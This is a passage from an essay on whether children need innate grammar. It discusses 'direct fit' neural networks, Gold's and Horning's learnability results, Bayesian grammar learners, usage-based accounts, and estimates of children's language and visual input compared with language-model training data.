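Later work supports the general idea without testing that prediction. In *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026) trained 1,224 networks on White adult faces, varying the number of people from 2 to 1,000 and the number of pictures of each from 1 to 300. They then tested how well the networks could tell whether two new pictures showed the same person, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Networks that had seen fewer than ten pictures did about equally well on White and Asian faces. Those that had seen tens of thousands scored 0.175 higher on White faces than on Asian faces, and their scores fell by 0.18 when the pictures were turned upside down. Guy and colleagues call this a proof of principle. Their networks learned from still photographs labelled with each person's identity, whereas an infant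 in its first year sees very few people, each of them many times. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* makes a stronger claim about vision in general, concluding from simulations that direct fit is a workable way to learn to see.

Direct fit explains why people are good at recognising the kinds of faces they have sampled and worse at recognising others. Grammar seems to be different, because Lasnik and Lidz emphasise that people who grew up hearing different sentences agree about nearly all new sentences. A defender of direct fit for grammar could answer that every child's sample of a language covers the same range, even if the details differ. That may be true, but it needs separate evidence because the face results don't bear on it.

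### The analogy with natural selection

The "nature" in the title refers partly to evolution, which Hasson and colleagues regard as the best-known case of fitting without understanding. Natural selection produced eyes and wings, although nothing in the process worked out the principles of optics or flight. Hasson and colleagues compare each part of evolution to a part of learning. Variation among organisms corresponds to variation in the experiences a learner samples. Genes store what has worked over generations, as the strengths of synapses do within a lifetime. Selection corresponds to the training objective, and many small changes add up in both cases.

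They also use the analogy to answer people who dismiss neural networks as black boxes. A biologist can have a good theory of how organs came about without a neat design principle for each one. Similarly, Hasson and colleagues argue that a network's architecture, learning rule, objective and training data explain it, and that nobody needs to translate its weights into rules. Chomsky instead asks for an account of the procedure in a speaker's mind that builds sentences. The two sides would therefore disagree about what had been explained even if they agreed that a network spoke perfect English. If researchers found something like a grammatical rule inside a general-purpose network, Hasson and colleagues would treat it as a by-product of structure in the training data, whereas Chomsky attributes structure dependence to the learner.

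Evolution is an awkward model for how much data fitting takes. It shows that a blind process can build complicated things given enough trials, but it has had over 3.5 billion years and, by Hasson and colleagues' count, trillions of generations, while a child has only a few years to learn its language. They also point out that evolution shares the sine-wave network's weakness, since an organism moved out of the environment its species has adapted to may die.

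### Three assumptions about the mind

Hasson and colleagues say that direct fit calls into question three assumptions that cognitive science has relied on: that the brain's computing resources are scarce, that its input is too poor to learn from without built-in knowledge, and that simple feedback is not enough for learning. They use Chomsky's account of how children learn grammar as their example.

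Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein grant that wiring and energy limit the brain, but they think it is premature to call it short of computing power while scientists understand its machinery so poorly. They estimate that a cubic millimetre of cortex contains about 50,000 neurons with some 6,000 adjustable synapses each, or about 300 million synapses. That is more than twice the number of parameters in FaceNet, a face-recognition network.

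Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein's main point about feedback is that a learner can get it without a teacher, by predicting what comes next and checking the prediction against what happens. This is a useful reply to the observation that parents rarely correct children's grammar, because every word a child hears can correct a guess the child has just made. But this feedback doesn't help the child choose between two grammars that predict the same words in everything the child hears.

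Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein discuss the input in a short, cautious paragraph. Their heading is a flat claim that the input is not impoverished, but beneath it they write only that recent measurements suggest the input "may be vast and rich". We may see "thousands of visual exemplars of many daily categories a year", with thousands of views of them at each encounter. For language, their evidence is that "a child is exposed to several million words per year". They add that neural networks have found structure in data that people had not noticed, so human intuitions about how much structure the input contains may be unreliable. They end by asking, "How confident are we that multimodal inputs are in fact not so rich?", where "multimodal" means coming through several senses at once.

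The question is a fair one for anybody who has called the input poor without measuring it. But asking it doesn't establish that the input is rich, and neither do the works Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein cite. Their source for the recent measurements is Zyzik's *The Role of Input Revisited* (2009), a review that compares nativist theories with usage-based ones. Zyzik accepts that children rarely hear questions like "Is the man who is tall happy?", calls the positive evidence for them "indeed meager", and looks for the richness in indirect evidence instead.

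The figure for words comes from *Predicting the birth of a spoken word* (Roy, Frank and colleagues, 2015). Roy and colleagues recorded one boy's home life and transcribed about 8 million words, including his own, from when he was nine months old until he was two. Several million words a year is a reasonable estimate for this boy, though not necessarily for other children. The researchers also studied when he first said each word. They found that how distinctive a word's setting was, meaning the place, the time of day and the conversation in which people used it, predicted this better than how often he had heard the word.

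Seeing a chair from a thousand angles is good training for recognising chairs, but it doesn't directly show a child which "is" moves to the front of a question. It might help indirectly by giving the child clues to what sentences mean, which, as noted earlier, can be evidence against some grammars. Hasson and colleagues don't develop this point for grammar, though it is probably the best use they could make of their visual evidence.

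### What GPT-2 could show in 2020

Hasson and colleagues cite language models, above all GPT-2, as evidence that a network can acquire syntax from examples. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2 as a model trained simply to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, taken from more than 8 million documents. It had 48 layers and over 1.5 billion parameters. Without training for any particular task, it could answer questions, summarise and translate to some degree. Hasson and colleagues are surprised that such models may also pick up some syntax, and they cite several studies that looked for it.

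GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text is about 8 billion words, according to *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024), which estimates that English-speaking children are exposed to 2 to 7 million words a year. At the higher rate, a child would need more than 1,100 years to hear as much as GPT-2 was trained on. GPT-2 is therefore good evidence that ordinary text contains enough information for a network to learn some syntax without programmed rules, but poor evidence that a child's share of language does. Hasson and colleagues could not have settled this with GPT-2 in 2020, but researchers have since trained much smaller models. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) reports that human-like quantities of language are enough for networks to learn some complex syntax that researchers had earlier taken as evidence for innate structure.

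GPT-2 also had only text. Hasson and colleagues point out that it could not see, act or deal with other people, and that it could not connect what it read over hours and days as people do. A child gets far less language than GPT-2 but a great deal of other information with it. It is hard to judge how much grammar a child could extract from that other information by studying a model that received none of it.

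### What they concede

Hasson and colleagues think an animal's body, its sense organs, the layout of its neural circuits and the connections present at birth all limit what it can learn, so they do not think the brain starts as a blank slate. The retina, for example, processes images in sophisticated ways with wiring that evolution has largely fixed. Citing the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, they write that "the genome may impose exceptionally strong priors on learning", where a prior is a bias the learner has before it sees any data.

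They nevertheless see little need for innate domain-specific templates or innate explicit knowledge of rules. They argue that it would be inefficient to build in what a child can extract from the world. That is reasonable, but the dispute is over whether children can extract their grammar this way. Chomsky also does not think that children's knowledge of grammatical rules is explicit. A strong prior that made children expect rules to apply to phrases would fit Hasson and colleagues' description of the genome and much of Chomsky's argument. The two sides would still differ over whether such a prior concerned language alone.

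Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein also concede that the networks of their day "fail miserably" when a task requires extrapolating from one context to another. In written comments quoted in The Next Web's *Artificial neural networks are more similar to the brain than we thought* (2020), Hasson and Nastase add that people are bad at this too, and that many drive terribly the first time they meet snow. For rare cases in general, they say that collecting more data may not help, because most of the new examples will be common ones. They recommend sampling better, as an animal does when it moves around or seeks out novelty.

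Critics of the richness argument make a similar point about grammar. More everyday speech will mostly contain more everyday sentences, and questions with a clause inside the subject are rare. Active sampling may help less with grammar than with objects. A child can walk round a chair to see its back, but can hardly ask its parents to produce informative constructions before it knows which ones are informative.

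Hasson and colleagues' last concession is that direct fit does not yet fully explain how people discover laws of physics or learn calculus and apply it to new problems. They distinguish System 1, which is fast, automatic and often unconscious, from System 2, which is slow and deliberate. They believe that direct fit accounts for System 1 and that System 2 must somehow grow out of System 1. They put grammar learning in System 1, among the automatic abilities that only humans have, and cite the learning of syntax from text as an example of how far direct fit can go.

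In the same discussion, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein list recombining words into new sentences among the things human minds do that seem out of reach for direct-fit models. Chomsky set out in 1955 to explain the ability to produce and understand new sentences. Perhaps they mean that thinking of something new to say is deliberate, while putting it into grammatical form is automatic. In that case, their argument requires that the new sentences people produce and understand fall inside the interpolation zone of the sentences those people have heard. Their simulations used only curves, so they did not test this.

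## The argument that a general learner with mild preferences is enough

A third group of researchers accept Chomsky's point that the sentences a child hears fit many grammars. They argue that the child can choose among those grammars using preferences that also guide other kinds of learning, such as a preference for simple explanations. Much of their case depends on what a child can infer from never hearing certain sentences. For decades, many cognitive scientists believed that a mathematical theorem ruled out such inferences.

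### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold published the theorem in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), which treats a language as a set of sentences. A learner receives sentences of the language one at a time, forever, and nobody tells it which sentences are ungrammatical. The sentences can come in any order and repeat any number of times, as long as each one appears at least once. After every sentence, the learner guesses a language. It succeeds if it eventually guesses correctly and never changes its guess again, even if it doesn't know that it has finished. A family of languages is learnable if a single learner succeeds on every language in it, whatever the order of the sentences.

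Gold proved that no learner can do this for a family that contains every finite language and even one infinite language. A small case shows why. Take the sentences "It is cold", "It is very cold", "It is very very cold" and so on. The family contains every finite set of these sentences, plus the infinite language that has all of them. If someone claims to have a learner for this family, you can defeat it as follows:

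1. Repeat "It is cold" until the learner guesses the language that has only that sentence. If it never does, carry on forever, and it has failed on that language.
2. Alternate "It is cold" and "It is very cold" until the learner guesses the language with just those two. If it never does, it has failed on that one.
3. Keep adding the next longest sentence in the same way.

A learner that gets through every stage changes its guess infinitely often, so it never settles on the infinite language, even though you have given it every sentence of that language and no others, as the rules permit. If the learner instead guesses the infinite language early and the true language is finite, it can never recover, because no sentence it hears will contradict its guess.

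In *'Ideal learning' of natural language* (2007), the psychologist Nick Chater and the computer scientist Paul Vitányi note that Gold's result covers even finite-state grammars, which build sentences word by word without nesting phrases inside one another, as well as every richer class of grammar. Many people therefore took it as proof that children must have innate limits on the languages they consider. They reasoned that since children learn their languages without correction, the family of languages they choose from cannot be one that Gold showed to be unlearnable.

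The philosopher Kent Johnson examined this reasoning in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (2004) and found that writers on both sides had misread the theorem. The difficulty comes from languages that contain one another, as in the example. Any single language is learnable on its own, however complicated, since a learner that always guesses English will always be right about English. Even an infinite family of languages is learnable if no two of them share a sentence, because the first sentence the learner hears identifies the language.

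Johnson also rejects a popular reply to Gold's theorem, that children could notice which sentences never come up. The theorem applies to every possible learner, including those that prefer simple languages or treat a sentence's absence as evidence against it. The presenter can always hold back a sentence until such a learner has wrongly ruled it out, and can do the same again each time the learner corrects its mistake.

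Gold's rules differ from a child's situation in at least three ways. They allow any order of presentation, including perverse ones that no parent would use, they ignore how often speakers use each sentence, and they require the learner to get the language exactly right. Chater and Vitányi point out that two native speakers of English who differ over one rule disagree about infinitely many sentences, so exact identification is more than children achieve. Gold's rules are also too generous in one respect, because they give the learner unlimited time. A learner with a deadline can fail to tell even two languages apart if the presenter uses only sentences they share until the deadline has passed.

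Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's proof that no calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, a limit that causes no trouble for people who use calculators. He concludes that little of psychological interest follows from the theorem. I think that is a fair judgment of the theorem as an argument about children, but the worry behind it still needs an answer, because we have to explain how a child gives up a grammar that allows too many sentences.

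### What silence is worth

Suppose that one grammar allows ten types of sentence, another allows those ten and ten more, and speakers use all the types their grammar allows equally often. Each of the first ten types then has a probability of 1 in 10 under the smaller grammar and 1 in 20 under the larger. Each sentence of these types that the learner hears favours the smaller grammar by 2 to 1, and ten in a row favour it by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. The psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum called this the size principle. Both grammars allow everything the learner has heard, but under the larger one it would be a strange coincidence that none of the extra types had come up.

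A Bayesian learner multiplies these odds by its initial preference. If it began by thinking the larger grammar a thousand times more probable, ten sentences would bring it to about even, and twenty would put it at roughly 1,000 to 1 in favour of the smaller one. This lets a child abandon a grammar that allows too much without anyone correcting it. A single sentence that only the larger grammar allows would rule out the smaller one at once.

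The inference works only if what the child hears is a fair sample of what speakers say. Chater and Vitányi illustrate this with "goed". Adults are sure that it isn't the past tense of "go" because they have heard "went" countless times and would almost certainly have heard "goed" by now if it were correct. Under Gold's rules they could not be sure, because "goed" could be correct English and still not appear until after the billionth "went".

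In the example with ten and twenty types, half the sentences that the larger grammar predicts never occur. Disputes about grammar usually concern much rarer sentences. Suppose a child is considering a grammar that allows "What will Selim sell his car and?", and that speakers with this grammar would use such a question once in every 100,000 sentences. Each ordinary sentence then favours the stricter grammar by only about 1.00001 to 1, so the child needs some 693,000 sentences to reach odds of 1,024 to 1. That may be feasible, as the psychologist James Morgan estimated that children acquire their language after about 4.28 million sentences, a figure Johnson quotes. But if speakers would use the question once in ten million sentences, 4.28 million sentences give odds of about 1.5 to 1, which is very weak evidence.

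Hsu and Chater (2010) turned this kind of calculation into a method for estimating how much speech a child would need to learn a particular restriction. For example, English speakers say "give the museum a painting" but not "donate the museum a painting", and they can shorten "want to" to "wanna" in "Who do you want to help?" but not in "Who do you want to win?" A grammar that includes the restriction takes longer to write down, but it makes the encoding of every sentence slightly shorter because it reserves no probability for forms that never occur. The restriction is worth learning once the child has heard enough sentences for the total savings to exceed the grammar's extra length. By this measure, some restrictions were easy to learn from experience alone, while others seemed to need further help, possibly from innate knowledge.

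The child also has to know how often to expect a form before its absence can count as evidence. It could learn this from other words. *Variability, negative evidence, and the acquisition of verb argument constructions* (Perfors, Tenenbaum and Wonnacott, 2010) describes a learner that draws conclusions about verbs in general as well as about each verb. If most of the verbs it knows each keep to a single pattern, a few examples of a new verb in one pattern suggest that this verb does too, but they suggest much less if most verbs switch freely between patterns. Researchers had already used the same method to explain how children come to expect that names for objects go with their shapes, so the method is not specific to grammar. It is a worked example of what Cowie called enlightened empiricism, in which earlier learning constrains later learning.

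### Learning from a random sample

Two years after Gold's paper, the computer scientist James Horning showed that a learner could succeed if sentences came at random. In his Stanford thesis, *A Study of Grammatical Inference* (1969), each grammar gives every sentence a probability, and the learner hears sentences drawn independently from the true grammar. The learner starts with a preference for some grammars, typically the shorter ones, expressed as a probability for each grammar. It multiplies this starting probability by the probability of the sample under that grammar, and guesses the grammar with the highest result. Horning proved that the probability that this procedure settles on the best grammar approaches one. The sequences Gold used to defeat learners can still occur, but their combined probability is zero.

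One of Horning's examples uses ten strings of the letters a and b, such as "aba", "bbaa" and "baba", with 32 letters in all. A very short grammar allows any string. A slightly longer one allows only strings with an even number of a's, and all ten strings fit it. The shorter grammar starts out 256 times more probable. But at each letter it has four equally likely options where the stricter grammar has three, and over 32 letters this favours the stricter grammar by about 10,000 to 1. Horning put the final odds at about 44 to 1 for the stricter grammar (nearer 39 to 1 without his rounding). The ten strings overturned the initial preference without including any string that the stricter grammar forbids.

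Poor starting preferences only delay this learner, as long as they don't give the right grammar a probability of zero. Mistakes in the input also slow it down, but it can still learn the grammar if its assumptions about the kinds of mistake are roughly right. This somewhat weakens Chomsky's early complaint about the slips and fragments in the speech children hear.

However, Horning ran the procedure as a program and found it too slow for all but very small grammars. The learner has to try the candidate grammars one after another, and their number grows very rapidly as they get bigger. Horning thought the procedure couldn't learn the grammar of ALGOL 60, a programming language of the time, because too many simpler grammars would fit the data first. English is far more complicated than ALGOL 60. He suspected that children manage because they meet a simple part of the language first and the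 rest gradually.

Chater and Vitányi removed two of Horning's restrictions. Horning's learner considered only certain kinds of grammar, and the sentences it heard were independent of one another, unlike those in a conversation. Chater and Vitányi's learner considers every process that a computer program could carry out, with random choices allowed, and they assume only that one of these processes produces the speech the learner hears. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight, so the learner prefers short programs. It predicts the next word by combining the predictions of all the programs that fit what it has heard so far.

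They proved a limit on how often this learner expects something ungrammatical. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces speech with the same probabilities as the speakers do. Over an endless stream of speech, the probabilities that the learner gives to ungrammatical next words add up to an expected total of at most K/ln 2, or about 1.44K. The expected average over the first n words is therefore at most about 1.44K/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. A learner that kept allowing questions like "What will Selim sell his car and?" would keep giving them probability, and the total would eventually exceed the limit.

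The limit is of little use for explaining childhood learning unless K is small. If K were a million bits, about the size of a small photograph, the theorem would guarantee an average of one error in a hundred words only after 144 million words, or more than 20 years of listening at 7 million words a year. The real K could well be larger, since the program has to reproduce what people choose to talk about as well as their grammar. The learner might make far fewer errors than the limit allows, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

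Chater and Vitányi refute the claim that no amount of positive evidence could teach a child what its language forbids. They say, however, that their results do not show that children can learn language from positive evidence, because the proof allows unlimited data and because no computer could carry out the learner's calculations exactly. A real learner would have to approximate them, and nobody knows how much worse it would do. Chater and Vitányi also assume that the input contains no ungrammatical sentences. Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2011) later strengthened the result, showing that for a wide class of languages a learner can recover the exact process that generates the sentences. Clark and Lappin (2013), in *Complexity in Language Acquisition*, also fault arguments from missing negative evidence for ignoring probability.

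### Why every learner needs a preference

A learner with no preferences at all could not do the same. In 1996 the computer scientist David Wolpert proved that, averaged over all possible rules, every learning method does equally well on cases it has not seen. This is one of several "no free lunch" theorems. In the earlier example of a learner that has seen 1,000 of 1,024 combinations of features, nearly 17 million rules fit everything it has seen. Averaged over those rules, any method, including tossing a coin, gets 12 of the remaining 24 cases right.

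The theorem gives equal weight to every rule, and almost all of those 17 million rules have no pattern. A learner that prefers simple rules does worse than chance on some rules and better on others, and it does well in practice if the rules it encounters tend to be simple. So the theorem shows that learning requires some bias, but it doesn't establish which bias, or whether that bias is innate or concerns language. Chater and Vitányi's learner meets this requirement because it prefers short programs.

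Lasnik and Lidz call the poverty of the stimulus argument "essentially equivalent to the problem of induction", David Hume's observation that past experience never logically guarantees anything about new cases. If the argument is only that, Cowie's objection about curries applies, and Chomsky still has to show that learners need a bias about language, not just some bias.

The linguists Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz think the mathematics supports a stronger nativist conclusion than this. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) describes a trade-off between the range of languages a learner can acquire, the kinds of data it can learn them from, and the time and data it needs. Chater and Vitányi's learner can acquire any computable language because they limited the kinds of data and allowed impossible computations. Gold had found in 1967 that all computable languages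 become learnable if the order of presentation is limited to certain computable sequences. Kodner, Payne and Heinz know of no method that learns all computable languages with a feasible amount of time and data. They conclude that a child, whose time and data are limited, must consider only a restricted set of grammars.

This is a strong objection to the hope that a learner open to every possible language could also learn quickly. But Kodner and colleagues are using the broad sense of universal grammar, which nearly everyone accepts, when they ask what the necessary biases are "if not some form of the Universal Grammar". The restriction might come from limited memory, or from a general tendency to group things into nested parts. Hatfield (2007), in the preliminary working paper *The Biological Endowment for Language*, similarly argues that even if a poverty argument is sound, several quite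 different endowments could explain the result, including learning abilities that people use across many domains.

### Choosing a grammar for Adam

Supporters of the general learner could make a better reply by testing one on the speech that a child actually heard than by citing a theorem about unlimited data. In *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles* (2011), Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier did this by asking whether ordinary speech to a child favours a grammar with phrases inside phrases, if the learner starts with no preference for that kind of grammar.

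Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier used recordings of adults talking to Adam, an American boy whom the psychologist Roger Brown and his team followed from the age of two to five. They replaced every word with its part of speech, so that "Eagles fly" became a noun followed by a verb. They removed ungrammatical sentences and some of the more complicated constructions, which left 21,671 sentences of 2,336 different types. They counted each type once, however often Adam had heard it.

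They compared these kinds of grammar:

| Kind of grammar | What it allows | Length | Fit to the sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Only the sentence types already heard | Grows with every new type | Perfect |
| Anything goes | Any sequence of parts of speech | Very short | Very poor |
| Finite-state | Sequences built word by word | Between the list and anything goes | Fairly good |
| Context-free | Phrases nested inside phrases | Shorter than a finite-state grammar of similar fit, once there are many types | Good |

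A grammar scored well if it was short and gave the sentences a high probability, as in Horning's procedure. On the few sentence types that occurred at least 500 times, grammars without nested phrases scored higher, because even a short grammar can list a handful of short sentences. As Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier added rarer types, these grammars had to include the same patterns repeatedly. A context-free grammar can describe a noun phrase once and use it as a subject, as an object or after a preposition, while a finite-state grammar has to describe it again in each place, so the context-free grammars scored higher on the larger samples.

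The winning grammars, unlike the finite-state ones, also accepted "Do eagles that are alive fly?", although the sample contained no question of that form. Adam had heard indirect evidence for it, in statements with noun phrases that contained clauses and in simple questions. A grammar that describes noun phrases only once has to treat them the same way in statements and questions. In 2002, Pullum and Scholz raised the separate issue of whether children hear such questions directly.

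Berwick, Pietroski, Yankama and Chomsky objected that the learner only had to score grammars that Perfors and her co-authors had supplied, including a good context-free one, whereas a child has no such list. They also argued that a language can have phrases without having rules that refer to them. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier's grammar produces questions and statements separately, so it doesn't contain the rule Chomsky had asked about, which turns one into the other. It also doesn't explain why "Can young children who work hard write stories?" lacks one of the meanings it might have had.

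The reply to the complaint about the list is that Perfors and colleagues were asking what the data favour, not how a child searches. They grant that children must be able to represent nested phrases. They deny that children need an innate preference for them, since their learner could represent grammars with and without nested phrases and chose between them based on the sentences it was given. They also used automatic searches to improve the grammars they had written, so the result did not depend entirely on their skill in writing them. *One Model for the Learning of Language* (2017) goes further, with a learner that has no list and searches a space of all computations. But the languages it learned were small and artificial, so it remains open whether a similar search could find a grammar of English in Adam's data.

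The complaint about rules is harder to answer. Finding that a language has phrases is a large part of learning structure dependence, but a child could know about phrases and still form questions by moving the first "is". A supporter of the general learner can reply that rules mentioning phrases give shorter descriptions once phrases are available. This is plausible for English questions, though Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier did not test it.

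### Starting from particular words

The usage-based account, whose best-known advocate is Michael Tomasello, describes what children say on the way to an adult grammar, which none of these models does. On this account, children begin by storing phrases they have heard, such as "Where's the ball?" and "Where's the cup?" They notice what the phrases share and form a pattern with a gap, "Where's the ___?" Later they find similarities between these patterns and form more abstract ones. Tomasello holds that the general abilities he credits children with are enough for this.

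In *First Verbs* (1992), Tomasello analysed a diary he had kept of his daughter's speech in her second year. She used "cut" only in the pattern "cut ___" at an age when she used "draw" in several, including "draw ___ on ___" and "draw ___ for ___". He argued that if she had a general rule for verbs and their objects, she should have applied it to both. In later experiments, he and his colleagues taught children invented verbs in a single pattern, such as "The sock is tamming" for a sock that was rolling. Two-year-olds seldom then said that someone was "tamming the sock", while older children did so much more readily.

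In *Early syntactic creativity* (2003), the psychologist Elena Lieven and her colleagues looked for the sources of one two-year-old's sentences. They recorded the girl for five hours a week over six weeks, then compared everything she said in one further hour with what she had said before. Of her 295 multiword utterances in that hour, 63 per cent exactly repeated earlier ones. About three-quarters of the rest differed from an earlier utterance by one simple change, usually a different noun in the same place.

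There is also evidence that children learn from not hearing a verb used in a certain way, as the size principle suggests. In 2008, Ben Ambridge and his colleagues asked children and adults to rate sentences such as "The clown laughed the man" and "The clown giggled the man". Both are wrong, but people rated errors with common verbs like "laugh" as worse than errors with rarer verbs like "giggle". A learner who has heard "laugh" thousands of times, but never with an object, has better grounds for ruling out that use. An innate rule about such verbs would not by itself predict the difference, although a nativist can accept that frequency affects how confident people are.

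Nativists reply that cautious speech isn't evidence that children lack a grammar. Children use many nouns with only "a" or only "the", which supporters of the usage-based account had taken as a sign that they lack a general rule for combining articles with nouns. In 2013, the linguist Charles Yang calculated what share of nouns a speaker who has the rule would be expected to use with both articles. Most nouns occur only a few times in any recording, so even this speaker would use many of them with just one article. The children's figures matched his calculation. The same problem affects Lieven's recordings, because an adult with a full grammar also repeats many things.

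Children also understand more than they say. In 2006, Yael Gertner, Cynthia Fisher and Julie Eisengart showed 21-month-olds two videos and played a sentence like "The duck is gorping the bunny". The children looked longer at the video in which the duck acted on the bunny. They had never heard "gorp", so they must have known something general about the order of subject and object. This is evidence against the view that two-year-olds know only patterns tied to single verbs, but it doesn't show that the general knowledge was innate, since these children had been listening to English for 21 months.

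In 2008 Ambridge, Caroline Rowland and Julian Pine repeated Crain and Nakayama's experiment on questions like the one about the tall man, using new sentences. Some children occasionally made the error of moving the first verb, which no child had made in 1987. A few slips are compatible with an innate constraint, because children may lose track of a long sentence while saying it. But nativists can no longer say that the error never happens.

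The usage-based account has most difficulty with restrictions that don't seem to match any pattern a child could store. Ambridge, Pine and Lieven argued in 2014 that many of these restrictions follow from what sentences are used for. Speakers use questions to ask about the main point of a sentence, so it sounds odd to ask about something the speaker has put in the background, such as a detail inside a clause that only identifies a person. This explains why English speakers reject some questions, but it is less help with "What will Selim sell his car and?", where the thing being asked about is no more in the background than the car.

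## How much children hear and see

A child who has heard more speech can conclude more from never hearing a particular form, so the amount of input matters for general learners as well as for direct fit. Hasson and colleagues took their figure of several million words a year from recordings of one boy. Estimates from larger groups of children broadly agree with it, although the highest total by age five is ten times the lowest.

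### Words by the age of five

The psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley produced the best-known estimate by recording 42 American families for an hour a month, starting when the child was about nine months old. Children in families on public assistance heard an average of 616 words an hour, and children of professional parents heard 2,153. Over five years of 14-hour days, those rates come to about 16 million and 55 million words, close to the 15 to 55 million that Yang and colleagues attribute to this work. But an hour a month is a small sample, and the poorest group had only six children. The visits were usually in the early evening, when families talk a lot, and some parents may have talked more because they had a visitor.

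Jill Gilkerson and colleagues avoided most of these problems in 2017. Children from 329 families around Denver wore a small recorder in a pocket for a whole day, usually once a month, and software estimated how many words adults had said near them. The average was about 12,300 words in 12 hours, equivalent to 82 minutes of speech at 150 words a minute. That comes to 22 million words in five years. Yang and colleagues give a range of 10 to 35 million for this study.

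In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2023) took a high and a low rate from earlier research, about a million words a month for children surrounded by talk and about 100,000 for children who hear little. Over five years, those rates give 60 million and 6 million words. Most of this range reflects differences between children, not uncertainty about a typical child.

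The three estimates also count different things. Hart and Risley were interested in what parents said to the child. Gilkerson's software counted any adult speech that reached the recorder clearly, usually from within about ten feet, but left out speech from other children, television and people talking over one another. Frank's upper figure covers all the language that people around the child produce. Hourly rates also vary widely, from 972 to 2,729 adult words in the studies that *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior* reviews.

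Hart and Risley's work led to the claim that poor children hear 30 million fewer words than rich children by the age of four. Gilkerson and colleagues found a gap of about 4 million words between children whose mothers had finished college and those whose mothers had the least education. They found a gap of 30 million only between the most and least talkative 2 per cent of families. *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents* (Bergelson and colleagues, 2023) found that socioeconomic status did not explain how much adult talk children heard, but that children who heard more talk vocalised more.

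If children at both ends of this range acquire the same grammar, then 6 million words must be enough for a learner with whatever biases children have. A nativist can take this to suggest that grammar depends little on the amount of speech children hear. A supporter of direct fit can answer that 6 million words is already a dense sample of the common constructions, and that the other 54 million mostly repeat them.

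### Three years in fifteen homes

Hasson's laboratory has since collected far denser recordings. In *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*, Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues (2026) report putting cameras and microphones in the main rooms of 15 American homes with a total of 17 infants. The equipment ran for 12 to 14 hours a day over a median of 944 days and produced about 1.18 million hours of recordings.

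That total counts the same hour several times, because each home had between 4 and 14 devices. Raviv and colleagues have so far located the infant in the recordings from eight homes, which cover between 4,769 and 12,307 hours of each family's life. In 1,460 to 6,169 of those hours, the software found speech in a room where the infant probably was. We can't convert these hours into words by multiplying by a normal speaking rate, because the software worked minute by minute and counted even a minute with only two words as speech.

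The recordings are also hard to transcribe. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of words that a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. When Raviv and colleagues compared the software's transcript with a human one, the rate was 0.51. Two people transcribing the same recordings differed from each other almost as much, at 0.49, because so much of the speech was faint or in the background. Transcripts of this quality are good enough for estimating how much a family talks, but they are much less reliable for counting rare questions, since "Is the man who is tall happy?" and "Is the man who tall is happy?" differ only in word order.

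The main result so far is that in every home a few words were very common and most were rare, in similar proportions, but families differed a good deal in how often they used particular words. Short samples missed these differences. One child who learned a rule without hearing the deciding sentences would be enough to support the poverty of the stimulus argument, but researchers can look for such a child only if they have recorded most of what individual children hear.

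### A child's words and a language model's

Frank compared children with language models trained on between 500 billion and 3.6 trillion tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and in English it averages about three-quarters of a word. Training sets have since grown, and in 2025 Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 27 trillion words, for its Qwen3 models. That is 450,000 times as many words as a child at the top of Frank's range has heard by the age of five, and 4.5 million times as many as a child at the bottom.

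Children's input is therefore tiny compared with what modern language models learn from. Frank considers three reasons why children might need so much less: evolution has prepared their brains, they have senses other than hearing, and they take part in conversations that adults adapt to them. What evolution provides could include Chomsky's universal grammar, but also innate ideas about objects and people. Hasson and colleagues emphasise the role of the other senses.

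Frank also warns that some of the gap may come from the tests, because researchers give language models complex problems and give children simple tasks with a lot of help. He expects a gap to remain even with fairer tests, since adults can do most of the tasks researchers give language models, despite having heard and read far less than the models were trained on.

### What passes through the eyes

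The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated how much data a child gets through its eyes. In a 2024 interview, which the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* reproduces, he assumed that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, gives the arithmetic. Each eye has about a million nerve fibres, and LeCun assumed 10 bytes a second for each fibre. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds:

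2 eyes × 1,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes × 57,600,000 seconds ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

LeCun put the text used to train a large language model at 2 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child had received more than 50 times as much data. He was arguing that most human knowledge comes from observing and acting in the world, not that vision teaches grammar.

The answer depends heavily on the rate of 10 bytes a second for each fibre, which is probably his weakest assumption. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun later gave a lower figure for a four-year-old's visual data, about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly equal to all the text on the internet. With the same number of waking hours, this implies slightly under one byte a second for each fibre. Physiology supports the lower rate. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues measured the signals leaving guinea pigs' retinas and estimated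 that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits, or 1.25 million bytes, a second. For two eyes over 16,000 hours, that comes to 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

Most of this data is repetitive. At Koch's rate, a child who looks around a kitchen for a minute receives 150 million bytes, nearly all of them about the same kitchen. LeCun accepts this but regards it as an advantage, because a network can learn by predicting missing parts of its input only if those parts are related to the rest. He is right, but the repetition also makes the number of bytes a poor guide to how much there is to learn. Much of the data that isn't repetitive is detail that nobody could predict, such as the texture of a carpet that has just come into view. LeCun says that training networks to predict every such detail has failed, and he designs his own networks to ignore unpredictable details.

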